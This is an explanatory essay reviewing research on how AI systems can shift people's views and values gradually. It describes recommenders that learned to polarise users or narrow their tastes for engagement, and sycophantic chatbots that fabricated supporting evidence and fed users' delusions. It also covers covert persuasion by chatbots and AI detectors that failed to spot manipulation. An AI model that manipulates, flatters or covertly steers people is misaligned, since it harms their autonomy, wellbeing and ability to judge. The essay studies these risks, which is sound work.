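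## Gradual change that no one plans

The AI persuaders in those experiments all argued for a position. But an AI system could also change people's views gradually, even if neither its developers nor its users intend it to.

This kind of drift goes far only if the small shifts have a consistent direction, and without a persuader, something else has to provide it. Suppose each conversation moves someone's view by one point. If every shift goes the same way, 100 conversations will move them 100 points. If each shift is equally likely to go either way, they will end up, on average, only about 8 points from where they started.

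### Users who are easier to please

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles to show each person, and developers often train it to get as many clicks as possible. It can do this by learning what people like. But some tastes lead to more clicks than others, so it can also get more clicks by changing what people like, as the AI did with Bob.

Suppose a news app is choosing what to show a reader called Tom for two weeks:

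| What the app shows | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of stories | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only political scandals | 40 | 80, because Tom is now hooked | 120 |

An app that maximizes clicks one week at a time will show Tom the mixture in both weeks. An app that maximizes total clicks over both weeks will show him the scandals, which get 10 fewer clicks in the first week but 30 more in the second. Nobody at the company has to want Tom to become obsessed with scandals. The app doesn't even need a description of his tastes, because it can find out which sequence gets more clicks by trial and error with thousands of readers.

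Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with imaginary users whose tastes shifted towards what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably and so were easier to serve. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the long run. A third also aimed for long-run engagement, but earned extra points for choices that suited users' initial tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

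| Recommender | Value of the chosen items by users' current tastes | Value of the same items by their original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long run, with extra points | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The ordinary long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. It moved almost everyone towards the same tastes, which were easy to serve. The one-step recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far, so a system can shift people's tastes without planning ahead.

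People can also shift in different directions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender on five imaginary users, each shown 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

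The most left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If the recommender showed this user 30 left-wing articles, it would get about 12 clicks. But if seeing eight right-wing articles first raised the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one to 75 per cent, the recommender would get about one click from those eight and 16 or 17 from the other 22. Annoying the user would therefore gain it about five clicks.

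The trained recommender did something similar. With a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the articles to identify the user's side, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then went back to left-wing ones. It used polarisation on every user except the centrist. Left-wing users became more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, so a researcher who measured only the average change might have found none.

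Both teams built the crucial effect into their simulated users, so their simulations are good evidence that a system can learn to exploit it, but they can't show that real people respond this way. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind happens in practice.

Field experiments have since tested whether real feeds change political views, with mixed results. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) changed some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds to show the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, they report that these people spent less time on the platforms but showed no measurable change in political attitudes after three months.

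In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested what happened when X users switched between a newest-first feed and the algorithmic one. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues within seven weeks, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after leaving the algorithmic feed.

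This might help explain the result on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers only switched the algorithm off. If the algorithm had already changed people's views or whom they followed, removing it for three months might not undo that. The experiment on X found a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to make people easier to please. The algorithm may have promoted posts that were already popular.

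### A chatbot that agrees with everything

Training chatbots on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The chatbot's agreement may push each user further in the direction they already lean, but it doesn't steer everyone towards the same view.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of people becoming convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots.

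To find out whether sycophancy alone could produce such a spiral, Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who reasons perfectly. The user starts out 50 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, when they are actually safe. In each round, the user voices one of the two opinions, and is more likely to voice the one they currently find more probable. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true fact at random, and each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user just voiced, making it up if necessary.

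Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot agrees and cites some evidence. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial should now be 60 per cent sure. After a second such exchange they should be 69 per cent sure, and after 12 in a row, over 99 per cent. The user may sometimes say that vaccines are safe, and the chatbot will support that too. But the more convinced the user becomes of one side, the more often they voice it, so the shifts stop cancelling out.

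When the chatbot was always sycophantic, about half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The others became just as sure of the truth, though they had no better reason to be. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10 per cent of its replies led significantly more users to false certainty than an impartial one did.

The researchers tested two remedies. Chatbots that could report only true facts misled fewer users, but they could still do harm by choosing which truths to mention, such as a real case of a severe allergic reaction. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much safer, especially when it flattered them often enough to be obvious. Even together, the two remedies did not eliminate the problem. Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral.

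Chandra and colleagues argue that if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, ordinary people probably are too. But the simulated user hears only from the chatbot and never forgets evidence. Someone who mentions the idea to a sceptical friend, or loses interest for a week, might not spiral. The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to cause a spiral under these conditions, but not that it caused the real cases.

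### What the chat logs show

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used an AI model to label the messages, and its labels agreed with those of human reviewers about 78 per cent of the time.

More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were very important, for example by saying that an insight could become valuable intellectual property. Conversations also continued longer after certain kinds of message. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to send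 them.

The study included these 19 people because something had gone wrong, and it had no comparison group of people who had long conversations without becoming deluded. If chatbots flatter everyone this much, flattery can't fully explain why these people became deluded when most users don't.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages to ask who was influencing whom. Their statistical model estimates how much a message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so too, and how quickly this influence fades:

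| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next reply, but this influence faded so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was greater. Both influences were brief compared with each side's tendency to continue as it had begun.

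About 42 per cent of the chatbot's influence on the user survives from one turn to the next, according to the table, so it could build up only a little. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, its influence on the user would level off at about 1.7 times that of a single message, by the same formula that limits a persuader whose gains fade. Its influence on its own later messages would level off at about 4.2 times, which is probably why Mehta and colleagues found that this influence was the largest on average. A user who had begun to have doubts would still be talking to a chatbot that kept returning to the delusion.

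The full model fitted the messages much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. But this shows only that the chatbots' messages helped to predict what users wrote next. Someone in the early stages of a psychotic episode might write something odd but not clearly delusional. If the chatbot spells out the delusion and the user then repeats it, the chatbot will appear to have influenced the user, even if the user would have said it anyway. An experiment could settle this, but as Mehta and colleagues point out, trying to induce delusions would be unethical. The logs also record only what people wrote, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's values changed.

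### When the chatbot gives way

People who disagree with a chatbot may influence it more than it influences them. Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 Americans for *Beyond One-Way Influence* and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some debated their topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. The others read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

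| Group | Average change in people's opinions (five-point scale) | Average change in GPT-4o's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with GPT-4o, which had personal information about them | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The people who debated did not change their opinions significantly more than those who only read. GPT-4o's position moved a lot, usually towards the middle rather than to the other side. The average gap between people and GPT-4o shrank from about 3.5 points before the debates to about 1.7 afterwards, mostly because GPT-4o had moved.

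The figures for people don't show whether GPT-4o persuaded anyone, because they count movement in either direction. With fewer than 90 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Chatbots did change people's opinions in much larger experiments, but those chatbots kept arguing for their side, whereas GPT-4o often gave way.

A chatbot that gives way will probably leave people's views unchanged rather than lead them step by step to a new position. It may also make them more confident, because they have just seen their opponent come to agree with them. Both sides also changed position less often as the debates went on, which doesn't fit the idea that longer conversations produce ever larger changes.

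Newer models also changed their positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent. The models debated other AI models rather than people, so these figures may not apply to ordinary conversations.

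Reading long political texts also generally moved models towards the politics of those texts. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers on political issues after such reading. Answers often still shifted when the researchers removed the sentences most closely related to a question, so a text's overall slant seems to matter as well as its specific arguments.

A user who fills a long conversation with material from one side may therefore end up with a chatbot that leans the same way. If they think the chatbot is a neutral adviser, its agreement will seem like independent support. This could strengthen the user's existing view, but would not push users in general towards any particular view. Geng and colleagues measured the models' answers immediately after the discussion or reading, so it is unclear how long the shifts last. A new conversation would normally start without them, unless the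 chatbot has access to earlier ones.

In ordinary use, people's views may not move steadily in one direction. Sarma and Rajan, in *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, analysed about 1.8 million exchanges from public collections of chatbot conversations. In more than half of the extended conversations, users' expressed opinions swung back and forth. The researchers estimated opinions from the wording of messages, so some swings may only reflect a change of subject. Still, the result suggests that the spirals of the 19 harmed users are not typical of long conversations.

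### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people in a much more consistent direction than a sycophantic chatbot, because it can offer everyone the same kind of suggestion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text as they wrote. The researchers had set it up to favour the view that social media is either good or bad.

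People tended to write posts that leaned the same way as their assistant, according to 500 independent judges. A survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had also shifted towards the assistant's view. No one had asked them to change their minds, and they were free to ignore every suggestion.

One explanation is that an assistant influences which ideas people consider. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but a biased assistant chose what to suggest. Suppose Maya has mixed feelings about social media. Her assistant suggests that it harms teenagers' sleep, then that it spreads rumours, then that it wastes time. She thinks all three points are fair and includes them in what she is writing. She might have agreed just as readily that social media helps people keep in touch with distant relatives, but the assistant never suggests it.

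*Reactive Writers* also describes how people adapt the AI's text to their own tone and experience. Maya might illustrate the point about sleep with a story about her brother. The argument would then feel like her own, and if people infer their attitudes from what they do, writing the post could make her more critical of social media. The study was not designed to prove that opinions change this way, and its assistant was deliberately biased, so a more neutral one might have much less influence.

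Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) extended the research to other social issues in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Warning them that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent this. That would make sense if the assistant's influence comes partly from the ideas it leaves out. A warning might make Maya check the suggestions more carefully, but she would still find them fair and still not think about her distant relatives.

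According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), earlier research found that paragraph-length writing suggestions can influence the opinions people express more than shorter ones do. An assistant that drafts a whole email might therefore have more influence than one that completes a sentence.

In these experiments the researchers chose the bias, so the change was planned, even if the writers didn't know about it. An ordinary assistant can have a bias that nobody chose. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) is about one such case. As *When Stereotypes GTG* summarises it, Indian writers who used an AI assistant described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. Their writing moved consistently towards Western norms, but their values may not have changed. The neutral chatbots in the experiment with Reddit dilemmas also shifted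 people's value priorities in a common direction, but only for a few minutes.

Writing assistants could produce repeated shifts in the same direction more easily than sycophantic chatbots, because someone might use the same assistant for hundreds of emails and reports. But Jakesch's participants wrote only one post, so it is unclear whether the effects would add up with regular use. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same biased assistant for several months and then take it away.

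## Whether AI could do better than people over months

A biased writing assistant pushes everyone the same way, whatever they already think. An AI system that was trying to change someone's values could instead choose each step to suit the position the last one had produced. No one has compared such a system with a skilled human persuader over several months, so the case for expecting AI to do better rests on an argument with five premises:

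1. One AI system can talk to a person often, remember everything they say and gain their trust.
2. It can judge the next acceptable step better than a human persuader can.
3. The shifts it produces last and add up.
4. Neither the person nor the people around them notice and push back.
5. An operator, or the system's own training, gives it an aim.

### Contact, memory and trust

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues that the main limit on persuasion today is the amount of time one person can spend with another. A campaign can show a voter an advertisement, but it can't send someone to chat with every voter each evening. Friends and partners have that time, and Barnes thinks they influence people much more, although good data are hard to find. An AI that spent as much time with someone as a partner does might therefore have a large effect without being unusually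 persuasive. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who urges a patient to exercise. Months may pass between appointments, but an AI could check in as often as worked best and would never get tired.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of regular contact with a chatbot in *Tailored to you* (2026). On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for relationship advice, such as how to set boundaries or plan a difficult conversation. Some used a chatbot with no memory of earlier days. Others used one given summaries of their previous conversations, or one given a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in about their personality, politics, values and recent life events.

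| Outcome | Trend over the five days, all groups | Effect of memory | Effect of questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose | None found | None found |
| Willingness to act on its advice | Rose | Lower after the first day | Lower after the first day, then rose faster |
| Personal details shared in the chat | Rose | Rose faster | No clear effect |

Closeness rose by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale between the first day and the fifth, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. People whose chatbot had memory shared more about themselves as the days went on, but didn't describe the conversations as more intimate than other people did. In a creativity test at the end, they also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's sensible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones.

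The lower willingness to take advice on the first day is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, only instructions on how to personalise its replies, so these may have put people off.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship.

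In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Yet people who had the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder each week when the conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, and rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Moderate warmth worked better than extreme warmth. Memory again made little difference to most results, although people clearly noticed it.

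These trials support the claim that people grow attached to a chatbot they talk to often, but they give less support to the idea that the chatbot needs to know a lot about them. Neither trial tested directed persuasion. The DeepMind chatbots had instructions to let the user guide the conversation. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants did debate British policies with a chatbot that argued in favour, but they picked the topics from a list of 25, so the arguments did not build towards a common conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues asked about values only in the questionnaire at the start.

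It is also unclear how much attachment helps a persuader. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues found a larger effect among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A chatbot may also win people over partly by agreeing with them. When Kirk and colleagues raised the model's warmth from the lowest setting they tested to the highest, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 per cent. A persuader has to disagree with people at some point, but small steps might make this easier, since a chatbot could agree with nearly everything someone says and still question one minor point.

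### Choosing the next step

A persuader who works in small steps needs to know how far the person will go at each step, as in the nineteen-step example. Burtell and Woodside give two reasons why AI might be good at finding these limits. It can write many possible replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. It can also learn from all its other conversations. A chatbot that has talked to 10,000 people about leaving their jobs may have learned which remark usually settles the decision, even if a user's sister understands them much better than it does.

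Developers can already train a model to pick the most persuasive reply, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But the reply that persuades best today may be a bad first step. Suppose a chatbot is meant to make Ruth, the nurse, care more about her career. A forceful argument about pay would move her 5 points today but make her wary, so the next day's conversation would add only 1. Asking what she used to love about her work would move her only 3 points today, but the next day's conversation would add 4. A chatbot that picks the most persuasive reply each day would move her 6 points in total, one fewer than a chatbot that plans a day ahead. To learn to plan ahead, a chatbot would need training on whole series of conversations.

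A large company could afford that training. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats. That is enough for a million series of 30 daily chats, which could all run in the same month. Finding out what worked would be harder. Barnes points out that what people say straight after a conversation is a poor guide, because they may not mean it and any change may not last. To reward a model for how people's values had changed six months later, a developer would have to wait more than half a year for each round of results.

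Extra information about a person has so far added very little to AI's persuasiveness in a single conversation. The DeepMind questionnaire covered much of what a persuader would want to know, but it did not increase closeness. The chatbots in that study weren't trying to persuade anyone, though, and a model might need practice to use such information. A human persuader who meets the person face to face can also see them frown or look away. No experiment has tested whether AI or a person is better at choosing a series of steps.

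### Making the shifts last

Barnes argues that a persuader only needs the person to trust it above other sources and to return before the effect wears off, so no single conversation has to change them permanently. This fits the model of fading shifts, in which daily contact can hold a person much further from their anchor than weekly contact can. It also makes long-term planning less important, because a system that was only good at short conversations could keep renewing its influence.

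She describes two systems that might work this way. One is a companion that about half of people would bond with over some months, and that would influence their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant so reliable on things people can check, such as train times and recipes, that they start to trust it on things they can't, including questions about values. When GPT-3 was a leading model, Barnes gave each system a 30 per cent chance of becoming possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, though she called her numbers "very made-up".

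Barnes also gives good reasons for doubt. People who were easy to manipulate would have done badly throughout human history, so evolution has probably left few easy ways to manipulate people. Political loyalties also change slowly. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money campaigns spent. However, the point about evolution applies best to brief contact with strangers and is less reassuring about a companion someone has trusted for a year.

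The experiment on basic income gives little support to the idea that small effects accumulate, but it was a weak test. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who heard at least one of the chatbot's arguments because of the experiment shifted by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A companion with Barnes's level of influence would presumably say more than the covert chatbot did.

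Kirk and colleagues' trial contains a more suggestive result. After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions of the AI believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious than people who had talked to cold versions. The difference was about 5 points out of 100. In a separate study, one conversation had no clear effect, and the researchers conclude that the belief takes repeated contact to change. But they questioned the four-week participants on the last day of contact and the single-conversation participants a month after they had talked to the AI. The single conversation may have had an effect that faded during that month, and the four-week effect might also have faded if the researchers had waited as long to measure it.

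### Noticing, objecting and leaving

People may notice that an AI is trying to change their minds even when it is subtle. People in Velez and colleagues' covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. Their sense that it was trying to persuade them rose by 0.13 standard deviations, about four times as much as their attitudes shifted. In the open conversation, it rose by 1.55 standard deviations, also about four times the shift in attitudes. The comparison is rough, but the covert chatbot may have been harder to notice mainly because it persuaded people less.

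People can notice an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded, as the success of the open conversation shows. Warnings can help, according to Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), although warnings about a biased writing assistant did not.

Over months, the bigger problem for a persuader is that people can leave. Velez and colleagues' covert group said they were less inclined to keep using the chatbot or recommend it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. If 5 per cent of unpaid users gave up each week, only about a quarter would be left after six months. The most annoyed users would be the ones who left, so the persuader might still have a large effect on those who stayed.

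Friends and relatives are another safeguard. If someone joins an extreme group, their family may notice new friends and missed birthdays. Private chats with an AI leave fewer signs, and they may also replace conversations in which someone would have objected. In the DeepMind trial, people whose chatbot had memory and people whose chatbot had no personal information both felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice after the five days than before. People who used the questionnaire chatbot showed no such fall, perhaps because it seemed less human. The trial had no group without AI, so the fall could have had another cause, such as spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

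Someone whose friends argue back will also keep less of each shift. Other AI systems could have the same effect, since a person can ask a rival chatbot about an answer from their AI companion. An AI persuader would do best with people who talk to few others and use only one system. In Kirk and colleagues' survey before the trial, 4 per cent of participants said they used AI every day for company or emotional support.

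### Where the aim would come from

An operator could give a chatbot an aim by changing its instructions. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users saw at once that something was wrong. A more careful operator could have the chatbot wait until the subject fits the conversation. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks what the user thought of a political debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates.

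Most operators would have little reason to change anyone's values. A restaurant that pays a companion app to recommend it wants a booking, and a campaign wants a vote by a certain date. Neither would gain much from spending six months changing how someone ranks tradition and achievement, but governments and ideological movements might. Barnes thinks the groups most eager to spread their beliefs and keep their members would benefit most from persuasive AI. Their rivals would then want to protect themselves and their children by allowing only AI that shared their beliefs. In the worst case, society would split into closed groups that could no longer reason with one another. She still considers persuasion about a tenth as great a threat as AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own.

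Training a model for engagement or approval can also give it a direction in which to push people. But a persuader needs to keep the same goal for months, and a model that has learned to please people may stop arguing for its position as soon as they disagree.

Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, worries about harm from an AI that has no such aim. Image-recognition systems can work well on ordinary photographs but fail badly on slightly altered ones, or on scenes unlike those in their training. Dai sees no reason why human values should be free of similar weaknesses. Our sense of what matters may be reliable only in situations fairly close to the ones we know. An AI that sincerely tried to help could take people outside that range, for instance by finding a moral argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. If it did so gradually, the person might accept every step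 and lose the reliable judgement they would need to object.

One reply is that people can stop and recheck an argument when its conclusion feels wrong, or reason about an intuition that seems odd. People have used reasoning to cope with cities, science and many other things our ancestors never met. But intuition and reasoning can go wrong together, as the history of cults shows. Dai's argument is an analogy, and it gives no way to estimate how common such weaknesses are. It does show why it would not be enough for an AI's developers to have good intentions. But it describes drift rather than incremental persuasion, so it doesn't help to show that AI would be better than a person at reaching a chosen goal.

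### What people can do that a chatbot can't

People who change someone's values over months usually have many more ways to influence them than a stranger typing messages does. A recruiter can surround a new member with believers, praise the member in front of the group, give them a title and make them feel ashamed to leave. If lasting value change usually comes from new companions and new habits, writing better arguments may not help much.

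Burtell and Woodside add that a human persuader, unlike an AI, has a body and a life. Someone who left a movement after ten years can describe what they lost because of it, but a chatbot telling such a story would be making it up. People also tend to adopt the views of those around them, and it is uncertain whether they conform in the same way to an AI in a private chat.

A chatbot could still change someone's surroundings by influencing their decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people said they had followed an AI's advice about their health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Advice to take a job in another city, or to see less of a particular friend, could change someone's values more than months of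 argument. But the chatbot can't choose the new colleagues or make them welcoming, as a human recruiter often can.

### More persuasive, cheaper or better at planning

People who say that AI will be better than humans at changing values may mean any of three things. One is that AI is more persuasive at each step. Short text conversations about policies provide good evidence that AI is more persuasive than human strangers, but no evidence about how it compares with friends or partners, or about whether it is better at changing values.

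They may instead mean that AI is cheaper and reaches more people. This is the safest of the claims. A human persuader paid $20 an hour to talk to someone for 15 minutes a day would work about 45 hours over six months, costing $900. Doing the same for a million people would cost $900 million, even if anyone could hire and train enough persuaders. AI needs no new staff for each additional user. Velez and colleagues gave a chatbot a single set of instructions and used it across 92,308 sessions. But an operator could shift a million people very slightly, perhaps enough to tip a close election, and still leave each person's values much the same.

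The remaining possibility is that AI is better than people at planning a series of steps, which incremental persuasion depends on. Nobody has shown that AI has this ability. The usual evidence that AI is persuasive doesn't show it, because the most successful systems argued for the whole position at once. AI's low cost could partly make up for poor planning, since a company could try thousands of sequences on its users and keep the ones that worked, even if its system couldn't explain why. But the company would still need a way to tell, months later, whose values had changed.

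### The missing experiment

To test the planning claim, researchers would need to vary both who does the persuading and how, over a period long enough for values to change. They could assign people at random to six groups, each of which would have a half-hour text conversation every week for six months:

| Group | Partner | What each conversation argues for |
|---|---|---|
| AI, gradual | AI | The next step from the person's current position |
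| AI, direct | AI | The whole change, every time |
| Human, gradual | Skilled persuader | The next step from the person's current position |
| Human, direct | Skilled persuader | The whole change, every time |
| Borrowed steps | AI | The steps that the AI chose for another participant |
| No persuasion | AI | Nothing, as the conversations are about unrelated topics |

If small steps helped AI more than they helped people, that would be evidence that AI is better at using them. The group given steps designed for someone else would test whether AI gains anything by tailoring the series to each person. If those steps worked just as well, a fixed script would be enough.

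Everyone would complete the PVQ-RR values questionnaire before the first conversation, after the last one and six months later. They would also make choices about matters the persuader had never raised, such as how to divide money between themselves and a charity. A different research team should run the final survey, so that it doesn't remind people of the conversations and briefly bring the old arguments back to mind.

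The experiment would be large but affordable. If small steps help AI more than they help people by a *d* of 0.2, the researchers would need about 785 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The human persuaders would work for nearly 19,000 hours, which would cost about $380,000 at $20 an hour and several times that for professionals. Paying the participants in all six groups at the same rate would cost about $1.1 million. The researchers would have to recruit many more people than they need, because many would drop out, as in the Italian study of weekly conversations.

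Consent is probably the greatest difficulty. Participants would have to agree to let someone try to change their values, and knowing this might put them on guard. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an attempt to make people care more about power and less about their families, so the researchers would probably have to choose a change that most participants would welcome, such as greater concern for others. People are likely to resist such a change less, so even if the AI clearly succeeded, the researchers wouldn't know whether it could lead someone to values they would have rejected at the start.

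## Detecting and resisting gradual influence

Until someone runs such an experiment, people who talk to an AI every day have no easy way to tell whether it is changing what they care about. If Ruth, the nurse, feels slightly less strongly about staying near her children this month than last, the cause could be the AI or a bad week at home.

### Why slow change is hard to see

Ordinary variation can hide a small shift. Teng and colleagues measured each change in a moral judgement as a percentage of the person's first rating. Two weeks after the persuasive conversations, ratings had moved by an average of 16 per cent in the chatbot's direction. After neutral conversations, the same measure had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, so a 16 per cent shift in one person would not have stood out.

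Memory is also an unreliable way to check whether one's views have changed. In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on bussing pupils to integrate schools. Days later, the students discussed it with a well-prepared confederate who argued against their view. Many changed their minds, then misremembered their original answers as similar to their new ones.

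A test of one conversation can't show whether small shifts add up. Yet Carrillo and colleagues point out that researchers often measure attitude change only once, at the end.

### One point a month

Suppose Ruth rates how strongly she puts family ahead of her career on a scale from 0 to 100. Her answers vary at random with a standard deviation of 8 points, and an AI lowers her true position by one point a month, with none of the change fading. The difference between two of her answers has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11.3 points.

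Researchers could also compare 100 people who use the AI with 100 who don't. Most of the random variation would average out, so the difference between the groups' average changes would have a standard error of 11.3 × √(2/100), or about 1.6 points.

| Comparison | True effect of the AI | Typical random variation | Clear result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, after one month | 1 point | 11.3 points | No |
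| Ruth, after a year | 12 points | 11.3 points | No |
| Two groups of 100, after one month | 1 point | 1.6 points | No |
| Two groups of 100, after a year | 12 points | 1.6 points | Yes |

Even after a year, Ruth's own two answers are weak evidence that her views changed, because about one in seven people with unchanged views would show a fall of 12 points or more by chance.

The control group also lets researchers subtract changes that affect everyone. If a recession made people in both groups put 5 points more weight on their careers, the AI's users would fall by 17 points and the others by 5. The difference would still be 12, but researchers who followed only the users would attribute all 17 points to the AI.

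If half of the total shift faded every month, the AI's effect would never exceed 2 points. The researchers would then need about 500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### Looking for change in the conversation

An auditor might avoid this long wait by looking for signs of influence in the conversations themselves. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

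In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim. In two of those, the aim was harmful, such as pushing risky investments, and in the other two it was meant to benefit the user.

Shen and colleagues then gave the transcripts to AI models. Some models used instructions from earlier research on detecting manipulation, while others tried to predict the person's second rating.

| What the AI judged | Correlation with belief change |
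|---|---|
| Whether the text was manipulative, deceptive or unethical (eight scores) | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| How persuasive the chatbot was, from 1 to 5 | 0.14 |
| What the person's second rating would be (four models) | 0.38 to 0.46 |

The detectors barely tracked belief change because they looked for tactics, which can fail. Someone may ignore flattery but change their mind after one plainly stated fact.

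The comparison somewhat favours the predictions. The predicting models were given each person's first rating, which helps by itself because a rating that starts at 95 can hardly rise. Shen and colleagues also compared the detectors' output with only the size of each change, whereas the predictions had to match the direction too.

Even the best model accounted for only about 21 per cent of the variation, and its predictions were off by 14 points on average. Telling the models about the person's background and personality made little difference. Newer models might do better, but an auditor who wanted to track someone over many conversations would also have to worry about consistent errors, which add up, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. Llama 3.1 predicted changes that were 2.8 points too high on average, so over 12 conversations it could show about 34 points of change that never happened.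 GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, enough to hide a real rise of one point per conversation.

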